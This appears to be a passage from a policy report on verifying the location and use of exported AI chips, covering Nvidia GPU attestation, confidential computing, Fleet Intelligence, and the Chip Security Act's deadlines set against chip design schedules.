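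1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique private key into the GPU's fuses. Only a security processor inside the GPU can read it.
2. When the GPU powers on, code in read-only memory checks the signature on the first piece of firmware. Some boards have a separate security chip that checks it as well.
3. Each piece of firmware then helps to check and start the next. The driver on the server supplies some of these pieces, but the GPU runs them only if Nvidia has signed them.
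4. The GPU mixes its fused secret with measurements of the firmware to produce a second key pair, used only for attestation. The fused key signs a certificate for it.
5. When a verifier asks for a report, the GPU signs a set of 64 records, each containing a hash of a component such as a piece of firmware, together with the driver and firmware versions.

The verifier then checks that the signature traces back to Nvidia through five certificates, one each for the attestation key, the individual GPU, the authority that provisioned it, the GPU model and Nvidia's root authority. Three come from the driver, which a dishonest owner might have altered, so the verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate. It also checks with an Nvidia server whether any of the others have been revoked. Finally, it compares the hashes with reference values that Nvidia publishes, and the GPU fails if any differ.

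A passing report proves that a genuine Nvidia GPU signed it and that the GPU started with firmware Nvidia recognises. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the hardware also prevents anyone from changing the firmware between loading and the next reset. None of the report's 64 records shows where the GPU is or what it is being used for, so an H100 training a weapons model in Shenzhen could produce the same report as one forecasting the weather in Kuala Lumpur.

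The report also can't show that the approved firmware is free of flaws. When Gu and colleagues scanned an H100's control registers from the server, confidential mode hid most of them, returning zero for 99.78% of reads. But 1,042 locations still returned other values, and Nvidia has not published what those locations do. The researchers also found unprotected details in some messages between the processor and the GPU, and reported them to Nvidia.

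Nor does a report identify the server that the GPU is in. Nertney and Gilson (2026), both Nvidia engineers, said in a June 2026 conference talk that binding separate components into one trusted system is an open problem. Without that binding, a valid report from one device might be passed off as coming from another. This matters little when a distant landmark uses the strict bound, because relaying a message through another machine only adds delay. It matters more to an inspector at a rack, who wants to know that the reply came from the GPU inside it.

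### Confidential computing across many GPUs

Nvidia has extended confidential computing to work on more than one GPU at a time. Older descriptions often say it works on only one, which would make it useless for large training runs. That limit applied to the machine Gu and colleagues tested, which contained eight H100s but could protect only one.

| Generation | Largest protected group described | Traffic between GPUs |
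| --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper (H100, H200) | 8 GPUs in one server | Not encrypted |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | 8 GPUs in one server | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 GPUs in one rack | Encrypted |

On Hopper, Nvidia left the traffic between GPUs unencrypted to improve performance, though attestation covers the switches as well as the GPUs. Vera Rubin is the first platform to protect a whole rack, according to VentureBeat. Nertney and Gilson's talk also covered a way to protect several machines together, which a frontier training run would need.

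Encryption slows GPUs somewhat. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same work on B200s with confidential computing on and off. Well-configured software for answering users' questions lost about 1–3% of its speed, while training on eight GPUs lost 10–13%, because GPUs that train a model together exchange far more data. Poorly configured software lost 30–40%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, but Nvidia reports similar figures in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, with losses of 1.0–7.5% for a large model answering questions on B300s.

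If training on a cluster of 100,000 GPUs lost the same share of its performance, the developer would lose the equivalent of at least 10,000 GPUs. Few developers would accept that unless the law required it. Location checks could avoid most of this loss, because they need the key and the signature but not the encrypted traffic. Nertney and Gilson describe extending attestation beyond confidential computing to uses such as fleet monitoring.

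Confidential mode also interferes with usage reporting. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that full confidential mode switches off the performance counters, since someone could use them to infer what a customer is running. A separate developer mode keeps the encryption and turns the counters back on, but the counts would still pass through the owner's software.

### A location check as a software update

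A location check needs much less. A small program on the server receives a random challenge from a landmark, has the GPU sign a reply that includes it, and sends the reply back. James Petrie, who proposed the security blocks described earlier, argues that Nvidia's documentation shows the chips already contain the key needed to sign the reply. He is quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

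The program and the server also add some delay. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode added about 12 microseconds to each command sent to a GPU, and that a command took about 31 microseconds in an eight-GPU setup. At fibre speed, even 31 microseconds adds only about 3 km to the distance a landmark can prove. Producing a full attestation report probably takes much longer, since the GPU must assemble and sign the records. Asad and Grunseid did not time that step, and how long it takes may determine how useful the check is near a border.

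Researchers have demonstrated location verification on H100s, using Google Cloud Run servers as landmarks. Transformer's article calls the demonstration successful but doesn't name the team or give the accuracy, and Avellar and Grunewald describe the H100 prototype as rudimentary. The demonstration is good evidence that the existing parts can work together, but not that they can locate a chip precisely enough to enforce export controls.

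*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes an experiment that timed replies from a cloud GPU machine to 30 vantage points around the world. The tightest bound on the machine's location was a circle with a radius of 3,168 km. This ruled out 9 of 11 false locations, but a circle of that size around Singapore would include Guangzhou. The experiment timed the machine's replies rather than signatures from the GPU, so a real check would add signing time. It also found that one vantage point's registered position was clearly wrong, because the reply arrived faster than light could have made the trip. Wrong positions would be a serious problem for a regulator, even if the errors were accidental.

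More landmarks in the right places would tighten the bound. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of 100–500 servers, each costing roughly $25,000 a year, which matches the annual network cost given earlier. Renting existing cloud servers, as the H100 demonstration did, might be cheaper and faster, but the verifier would then have to trust the cloud company to report its servers' locations truthfully.

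Some customers will object to telling anyone where their chips are. For chips in the protected enclosures described earlier, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests reversing the exchange. The device would contact the landmark, work out its own location and report only that it is in a permitted area. This protects privacy better, but the verifier would have to trust the device's clock as well as its key.

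### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

The Star's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025), a Reuters story, says that Nvidia had privately demonstrated location-verification software by December 2025. The software estimated a GPU's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, and an Nvidia official compared its accuracy to that of other internet-based services. This suggests it could identify the country a GPU is in, but perhaps not the building.

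In its announcement that month, Nvidia presented the product as an optional, customer-installed service for monitoring the health of large groups of GPUs. It also said that its GPUs "do not have hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". In a narrow sense, that statement is compatible with a location check, because software would do the measuring rather than a dedicated circuit, but this distinction may not reassure customers worried about surveillance.

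The product, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026, according to Converge Digest (2026), and is free to owners of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. A program on each server, called the agent, collects:

- power use, temperature and clock speed
- how busy the GPU and its memory are
- errors and faults
- driver versions and other details of the server and its network connections.

The agent sends these data to Nvidia's cloud service, where customers can view them on a dashboard. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* says the service keeps the data for 365 days by default. The agent can't change the GPU's settings, and its code is public, so customers can check what it sends. They can also run it in an offline mode, in which it only writes to local files (Nvidia, 2026).

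Once a day, or on demand, the service requests an attestation from each GPU and compares the result with Nvidia's reference values. According to Nvidia, this works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin but not on Hopper, although H100s can sign attestations in confidential mode. The gap is important because many of the chips that have reportedly reached China illegally are H100s. In December 2025, the Nvidia official told Reuters that the company was examining options for older generations.

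Nvidia's launch post for Fleet Intelligence doesn't list location measurement among the features. The dashboard groups machines by "compute zone", which could be a data centre or a country, but *Inventory*, a later page of Nvidia's documentation, explains that the customer's agent supplies this label. A smuggler could label a server in Shenzhen "Malaysia". As documented, Fleet Intelligence can show that a particular Blackwell GPU is genuine and running, but it relies on the customer for the location.

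Nvidia plans to require many cloud providers outside the United States to run Fleet Intelligence, which is currently optional. The requirement would do little against smuggling if Nvidia relied on the customer's label, so it presumably depends on the delay measurement that Nvidia confirmed in 2025, or something similar.

Fleet Intelligence also comes closer to usage reporting than any other product on the market described here, but a verifier who distrusts the chip's owner could not rely on its usage figures. The GPU signs the measurements of its firmware, but the figures for how busy it has been pass through software that the owner could alter. The reports go to Nvidia, so a government would depend on the company to pass them on.

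### How a firmware feature can be lost

Features in firmware and software are quicker to add than circuits, but they are also easier to remove, and the vendor might withdraw one. Nvidia has commercial reasons to do so. After US politicians called for location verification, China's cybersecurity regulator summoned the company to answer questions about backdoors. Nvidia could disable a location check without changing the chips, because a verifier needs the company's reference values and its list of revoked certificates. If Nvidia closed the services that provide them, the check could stop working. A law or contract could require the company to maintain those services.

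Owners can decline firmware updates. Gu and colleagues found that Nvidia distributes some of the GPU's firmware with its driver, which loads it each time the GPU starts. If Nvidia added a feature to that firmware, an owner could avoid it by keeping the old driver, whose firmware would still have a valid signature. Attestation would reveal the old version, and a verifier could reject it, but only if the owner let the chip reply. New AI software often needs a recent driver, which gives owners some reason to update, but a smuggler who only runs existing software can manage without one for a long time.

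A leaked signing key would do more damage. The GPU accepts any firmware with a valid signature, so whoever held the key could replace the original firmware with a version that sent false reports. The hashes in an attestation might still reveal the change, unless the altered firmware was the part that computes them. A leak would also affect every chip that accepts the key. In 2022 hackers published two expired Nvidia certificates for signing Windows software, and criminals used them to make malware look genuine. Those certificates could not sign GPU firmware, but the theft shows that a large chipmaker can lose control of signing material.

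Researchers have also used physical attacks to break some confidential-computing products. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, Nvidia's mode is meant to protect against basic physical attacks, such as a device that intercepts data on the connection between processor and GPU, but not against sophisticated ones. Gu and colleagues describe the same limit for the Intel and AMD processors that the mode depends on. This limit is reasonable for a product that protects a bank's data in a reputable company's data centre, but much less suitable for export control, where the verifier distrusts the person with physical access to the chip.

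### What a missing reply means

Confidential computing doesn't cover denial of service either, so an owner can always cut the power or the network connection. The verifier then has only the missing reply as evidence, but it is useful evidence because a smuggler can't easily avoid leaving it. If a diverted chip replies from China, a landmark in Malaysia will measure a longer delay, and if the chip stays offline, the registry will show that it has stopped reporting.

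But honest chips go silent too, for example when they break, sit in storage as spares or lose their connection. If a fraction *d* of chips have been diverted and gone offline, and a fraction *s* of the others are silent for ordinary reasons, the share of silent chips that have been diverted is:

`d ÷ (d + s × (1 − d))`

Suppose a registry lists 100,000 chips, 500 of which have been diverted and do not report, and 2% of the rest also fail to report in a given month. Of the 2,490 chips with missing reports, only one in five would be diverted. If honest owners could explain nine out of ten of their missing reports, for example with repair records, about 700 unexplained cases would remain, and more than 70% of them would be diverted chips. These rates are invented, but they show that missing reports are useful mainly when the verifier follows them up. Avellar and Grunewald recommend using location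 checks as a first line of detection, with video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong.

The meaning of a missing report also depends on the rules. If the service is optional, the customer may never have installed it, but if the law requires a reply every month, a missing one is a breach whatever the cause. One chip that stops reporting in a cluster of thousands is probably broken, but if 1,000 chips sold to the same new company all stop reporting in the same week, an inspector should visit.

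Under a treaty, it would be harder to find out why chips had stopped replying. A government could take a whole data centre offline and blame a cyberattack, and the other side could not tell from the missing replies whether the chips were idle or training a prohibited model. It would need on-site inspectors or other evidence, such as the data centre's electricity use.

### Licences that run out

Offline licensing restricts a chip that lacks a valid licence, so nobody has to interpret a missing response. It uses many of the same parts as a location check, including secure boot and signed messages. Petrie's security blocks, described earlier, would do this in dedicated circuits. His earlier, simpler proposal, from 2024, could be added to existing chips through a firmware update. The firmware would check for a valid licence from a regulator and limit the chip's capability once the licence was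 used up. The chip would need protected storage to record which licences it had used and a way to block older firmware.

Ansari cites a RAND analysis that suggests a related approach, in which extra logic would set limits on the H100's existing performance counters according to a licence. The counters would be as weak against a determined owner as they are when used to report usage.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* argues that reliable controls of this kind might let governments relax some export restrictions, because a chip that ended up in the wrong country could be deactivated. Nvidia would find deactivation hard to reconcile with its promise to customers that "there is no kill switch".

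Owners of chips already sold can avoid firmware licensing, just as they can avoid a location check, by never installing the update. The method is therefore more promising for new chips that ship with the licensing firmware installed and can't load an earlier version.

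## Legal deadlines and the time it takes to design a chip

A chipmaker can send new firmware to chips already in use, but adding a circuit requires a new chip design. A legal deadline therefore limits which verification features chipmakers can add in time. The main US bill on the subject, the Chip Security Act, covers location verification but not usage reporting. Congress had not passed it as of December 5, 2026, but it was close to becoming part of the annual defence bill.

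### How the bill changed

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) on May 8, 2025. It would have given the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to require location verification on every advanced AI chip before export. Licensed exporters would also have had to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been the target of tampering. Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced a House version a week later, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorses the bill.

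The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up draft from July, extends the deadline from 180 days to one year. It also replaces "outfitted with", which suggests a part of the chip, with the looser "secured by".

In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a substitute version of the Chip Security Act, by a vote of 42–0 according to The Lobby News' bill-tracking page, *Chip Security Act*. Its main requirement, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), is that within a year each exported chip would need a mechanism that enables "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted" to a country of concern. An owner can prove that its chips have not been diverted even if they have no built-in verification feature, for example by letting an inspector count them.

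Huizenga offered a longer text for the defence bill on June 28, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It accepts four kinds of mechanism:

- periodic audits or inventories at the chips' approved destination
- periodic statements that no chips are missing, from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another organisation that the Secretary considers reliable
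- ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware
- any other method that the Secretary finds can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

The "attestations" in the amendment's second option are statements made by a company, not signed by a chip. A US cloud company that fully controls the operation, repair and disposal of its chips abroad could use this option without any verification feature. A company's statement is a weaker check than a ping or a visit, the only two methods that met all the criteria in CSET's comparison.

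Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can hide evidence before they arrive. The Commerce Department could fix this by requiring surprise visits in its regulations, since the definition doesn't rule them out.

### Who would have to comply

The June amendment covers chips designed or marketed for data centres and leaves out ordinary central processors and most network-switch chips. It applies when a company exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. The requirement would therefore not apply to a chip already installed abroad that never changes hands, or to any chip in the United States. A foundry would have no duties under these rules unless it also designed the chip.

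The Secretary could keep the registry that location checks depend on, recording each exported chip's location and current user, and could require designers, sellers and distributors to supply the information. The final regulations could also require a report to the Bureau of Industry and Security if a mechanism still can't confirm that a chip is where it should be after a reasonable time for repairs. A missed location check would then have a legal consequence, but not every broken chip would be treated as smuggled.

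In return, the Secretary would have to tell Congress whether chips with these mechanisms could be exported to more countries under looser rules. Looser rules might matter more to a chipmaker than the cost of a few landmark servers.

### Stronger mechanisms and kill switches

Both the 2025 bill and the June amendment provide for a second stage, in which the Commerce Department studies stronger mechanisms and might then require them.

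| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First requirement | Location verification within 180 days | Any accepted way of detecting diversion, within one year |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years, then every year for three years |
| Checks on what a chip is used for | The study must cover "workload verification methods" | Not mentioned |
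| Smuggled chips | The study must cover ways to change how they work | The study must cover ways to detect diversion and prevent tampering |
| Stronger requirements | The Secretary must impose any judged appropriate, within two years of the study | The Secretary may impose them, within two years of the study |

Neither text would require usage reporting. The 2025 bill would have made the department study something close to it, while in the June amendment it would fall under the general category of "any other method" for preventing unauthorised use.

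For the later study, the department would have to estimate each mechanism's effect on chip performance and whether it would introduce new vulnerabilities. It would also have to estimate the cost of defeating each mechanism at scale, which is a useful test of security. As with tamper-proof enclosures, a mechanism that a state could defeat one chip at a time might still do well on this test.

Nothing in the amendment may "be construed to direct" the Secretary to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or geofencing (making a chip work only in permitted places), or to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware. The Secretary would thus have no duty to require either kind of feature, but the clause does not ban such requirements. It is less clear whether the Secretary could choose to impose them under the second stage, and a company would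 probably challenge the attempt in court.

### Where the bill stood in December 2026

The National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, is an attractive bill to attach other measures to because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. By October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version, and negotiators then had to agree on a final text. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two versions.

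On December 3, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip bills for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's was the last approval needed. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include three bills in the defense bill: the Chip Security Act; the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; and the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment.

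Inclusion looked likely but not certain. Negotiators had not released the final text by December 4, both chambers still had to vote on it, and its deadlines could differ from those in the June amendment. In 2025 another chip measure, the Gain AI Act, was dropped from the defence bill after Nvidia, with White House backing, lobbied against it.

### How long an accelerator takes

Published design times vary widely, partly because companies measure them between different milestones. Google says it designed, tested, built and deployed its first TPU in 15 months, which the industry considered very fast. OpenAI's Jalapeño went from design to production in nine months. Earl Grey, the OpenTitan security chip, took 33 months from RTL freeze to its first appearance in a Chromebook. It is far simpler than an accelerator but needed long security testing, as a new verification feature also should.

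Whatever the design, manufacturing takes three to six months by the estimates given earlier, with the first chips arriving 8–12 weeks after tape-out. The first chips often have faults. In a 2024 survey by the Wilson Research Group for Siemens EDA, a maker of design software, only 14% of projects to design application-specific chips succeeded on the first manufacturing run, down from 24% in 2022. The rest needed at least one more run, and three-quarters of all projects finished behind schedule. The survey covers many kinds of chip, and large accelerator teams may do better than average, but Nvidia's Blackwell shows that they can have these problems too.

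A second set of masks costs between $5 million and tens of millions of dollars, but the delay can cost far more. If a company sells $10 billion of accelerators a quarter, a three-month delay postpones up to $10 billion in sales, more than 300 times the price of a $30 million mask set. A chipmaker will therefore resist any legal requirement to change a finished design, even if the new circuit is tiny.

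### What one, two and four years allow

A worked example shows which stages a legal deadline leaves open. Suppose a new accelerator follows this schedule, with one corrected manufacturing run:

1. Specification takes 4 months.
2. Writing and testing the RTL takes 12 months.
3. Synthesis and layout take 6 months, ending in tape-out.
4. The first manufacturing run takes 3 months.
5. Testing the first chips and correcting the masks takes 2 months.
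6. The second run takes 3 months.
7. Final testing, packaging and assembly take 3 months.

The schedule totals 33 months. The manufacturing times follow the estimates above, and the other figures are round numbers for illustration. This schedule is much slower than OpenAI's or Google's, but it allows only 17 months from RTL freeze to shipment, about half as long as Earl Grey took.

The table counts back from the date when chips with the feature must ship. "Month 7" means seven months after the law takes effect.

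| Last chance to make a change | Before shipment | Feature required in 1 year | In 2 years | In 4 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specification | 29 months | 17 months before the law | 5 months before the law | Month 19 |
| RTL | 17 months | 5 months before the law | Month 7 | Month 31 |
| Layout | 11 months | Month 1 | Month 13 | Month 37 |
| Corrected masks | 6 months | Month 6 | Month 18 | Month 42 |
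| Keys and fuses | 0–3 months | Months 9–12 | Months 21–24 | Months 45–48 |
| Firmware | None | Any time | Any time | Any time |

If a law sets a one-year deadline, engineers will already have frozen the RTL of any chip that will ship in time. They could still make a small repair with spare cells, write new firmware, and put a registered key in each chip during testing if the design has somewhere to store it. They could not add a root of trust to a chip that lacks one.

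The rule-making calendar narrows these options further. Under the June amendment, the Secretary has 210 days to tell Congress which mechanisms the department plans to propose, 270 days to publish draft regulations and a year to publish final ones. If the president signed that text on December 31, 2026, the report would be due by July 29, 2027, the draft rule by September 27 and the final rule by December 31. The requirement itself has the same one-year deadline as the final rule. In the worked example, engineers would have to order the corrected masks in month 6, before the first report in month 7. Even on OpenAI's nine-month schedule, a design started after that report would not reach production until month 16, after the one-year deadline.

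This is less of a defect than it seems, because the amendment requires only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day it becomes law. The requirement would also cover older models still on sale, whose circuits nobody can change. In practice, the first stage therefore requires software, company statements and inspections.

A two-year deadline would let a designer add a ready-made block such as Caliptra, but only if the architects had left room for it. The specification would have closed five months before the law, and the RTL would freeze in month 7, just as the department named its preferred mechanisms. A company that waited for the final rule in month 12 would have one month left to change the layout. Cautious designers could include a general-purpose signing block before they knew the details and implement the rest in firmware.

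Four years is enough for every stage if the designers know from the start what to build. If the final rules came out in month 12, the designers would still have seven months to write the feature into the specification. They could give a usage meter its own memory, keep its wiring out of reach of the owner's software, and test it on finished chips before the deadline.

The amendment's second stage gives chipmakers less time than that. The first study of stronger mechanisms is due after two years, and the Secretary then has up to two more to require any of them. A chipmaker that learned of a new hardware requirement from the study would therefore have at most 24 months to meet it, the same as under a two-year deadline. The specification of a chip that had to ship in month 48 would have closed in month 19, five months before the study came out. The Secretary could avoid this by publishing a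 draft of the likely requirements in the first year. The draft would fit naturally in the report due after 210 days, which already has to identify directions for research.

### The 2024 forecast and the wait for older chips to retire

Even after new chips meet a requirement, owners will keep using older ones that don't. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (January 2024), Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that on-chip governance mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and then about four years to spread through the chips in use.

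If the work had begun at once, development would have finished between July 2025 and January 2028. The simplest mechanism, Nvidia's optional location software, arrived near the early end of that range, by the time of a December 2025 Reuters report summarised in The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. Harder mechanisms have progressed more slowly. No leading chipmaker appears to have announced an accelerator with a usage meter that could resist tampering by the chip's owner, and January 2028 is only 13 months away. The forecast, which covered how long the work would take but not whether anyone would fund it, has held up for software and now looks optimistic for hardware.

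The four-year wait applies mainly to changes to a chip's circuits. Nvidia could offer new software to most owners of recent GPUs within weeks, although owners with something to hide would refuse it. If a law signed at the end of 2026 led to a new hardware feature in chips shipping from the end of 2030, most of the relevant chips would not have it until about the end of 2034, on the CNAS estimate. Petrie and Aarne estimate that older chips stop being useful for frontier work after 2.7 to 3.9 years, which would bring that date forward slightly, to between the autumn of 2033 and late 2034.

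A US rule currently reaches most leading accelerators because a few US companies design them and TSMC makes nearly all of them. By the early 2030s, fewer companies may depend on American designs and TSMC's factories. If Chinese companies were making competitive accelerators in large numbers by then, a verification feature in American chips would cover a shrinking share of the world's computing power, and buyers who disliked the feature could choose a chip without it. This is a good reason to start the hardware work early and to avoid making the feature so burdensome that it drives customers away.

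The June amendment includes a waiver to address that risk. The Secretary would assess each year how competitive foreign chips are, and could waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on US companies and conflicted with national security. There would also have to be enough foreign chips on the market not covered by the requirements to cause a problem that other export-control powers could not solve. Congress would get 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. The waiver protects US companies, but it could also end the verification scheme when smugglers and rival governments had the most alternatives.

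### The argument over feasibility

The chip industry has questioned whether the first stage is possible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) summarises a November interview with MIT Technology Review in which Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this".

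Foster's account is second-hand evidence from a sponsor of the bill. He said the representatives never put anything in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. But he has worked as a particle physicist and designed several computer chips, so he is better placed than most politicians to judge a technical answer. Before introducing the bill, he told Reuters, in *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*, that the technology was readily available and that much of it was already in Nvidia's chips. Independent experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed.

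Nvidia's recent actions support Foster's basic point. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring software. It described the software as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for government audits. It also said it would continue checking customers' sites after shipment, which resembles the first option in the June amendment. Bloomberg described the announcement as a shift from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*).

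However, the announcement doesn't show whether location checks would work against determined smugglers. Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers over 100,000 GPUs and is growing, but 100,000 is only about 0.5% of the roughly 20 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide. Nvidia's statement also doesn't explain how the software locates a GPU. The industry association is right that nobody has tested a location check on millions of chips whose owners might try to defeat it. But it is much harder to defend calling the bill "infeasible" when an exporter could comply by sending auditors.

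The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects instead that the mechanisms would make chips less secure and would still be unreliable at scale. It cites the Clipper chip, described earlier, as a precedent. An AT&T researcher exposed a major flaw in that chip in 1994, after repeated assurances that it was secure.

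The comparison with Clipper is only partly fair. Clipper gave the government access to private calls, while a chip that answers a ping signs a random number and reveals nothing about its owner's work. But the firmware that answers the ping gives attackers more code to exploit, and a registry of every exported accelerator would be valuable to thieves and foreign intelligence services. Under the June amendment, the Secretary is to prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks when developing the stronger requirements. For the first stage, the Secretary is to use feedback from companies and experts to keep the required mechanisms in line with best practices in security and privacy.

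### Backdoors and the fear of what comes next

Nvidia has publicly objected to backdoors and kill switches. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a company blog post that a kill switch built into a chip would be a permanent flaw that owners could not control and hackers could exploit. He distinguished this from optional software that owners control, such as a phone-finding service. His objection therefore does not rule out Fleet Intelligence, but an optional service is of little use for enforcement because a smuggler can decline it.

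China's government has also objected. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) discussed the accusation in August 2025, soon after Chinese regulators had summoned the company. When US lawmakers moved to add the three chip bills to the defence bill in July 2026, Beijing called the restrictions a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China has an obvious interest in opposing measures that would make smuggling harder, but its suspicion could still reduce Nvidia's sales, including in countries that don't want to smuggle chips.

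Supporters reply that the current system misses too much. At the Senate hearing on December 3, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang acknowledged that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs all three bills, said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged", according to Faisal. Supporters can also point to the kill-switch clause as evidence that the bill would track chips without disabling them.

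That reassurance may not last, because Foster wants to go further. In 2025 he told Reuters that he planned rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. The bill that followed left this out, but according to Newsroom America, he said in November 2026 that he would introduce stricter legislation in the new year, requiring an advanced GPU to have a verified licence before it could connect. Customers therefore have some basis for fearing that location checks are a first step towards remote control, although the Chip Security Act itself would not introduce such control.

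Chip design schedules would also limit how a licensing law could be implemented. If Congress passed one in mid-2027 with a one-year deadline, the RTL for chips due to ship in mid-2028 would already have been frozen in early 2027, on the schedule above. The licence check would have to run in firmware on whatever root of trust those chips already contained, and dedicated circuits such as Petrie's security blocks could only be added in a later generation.
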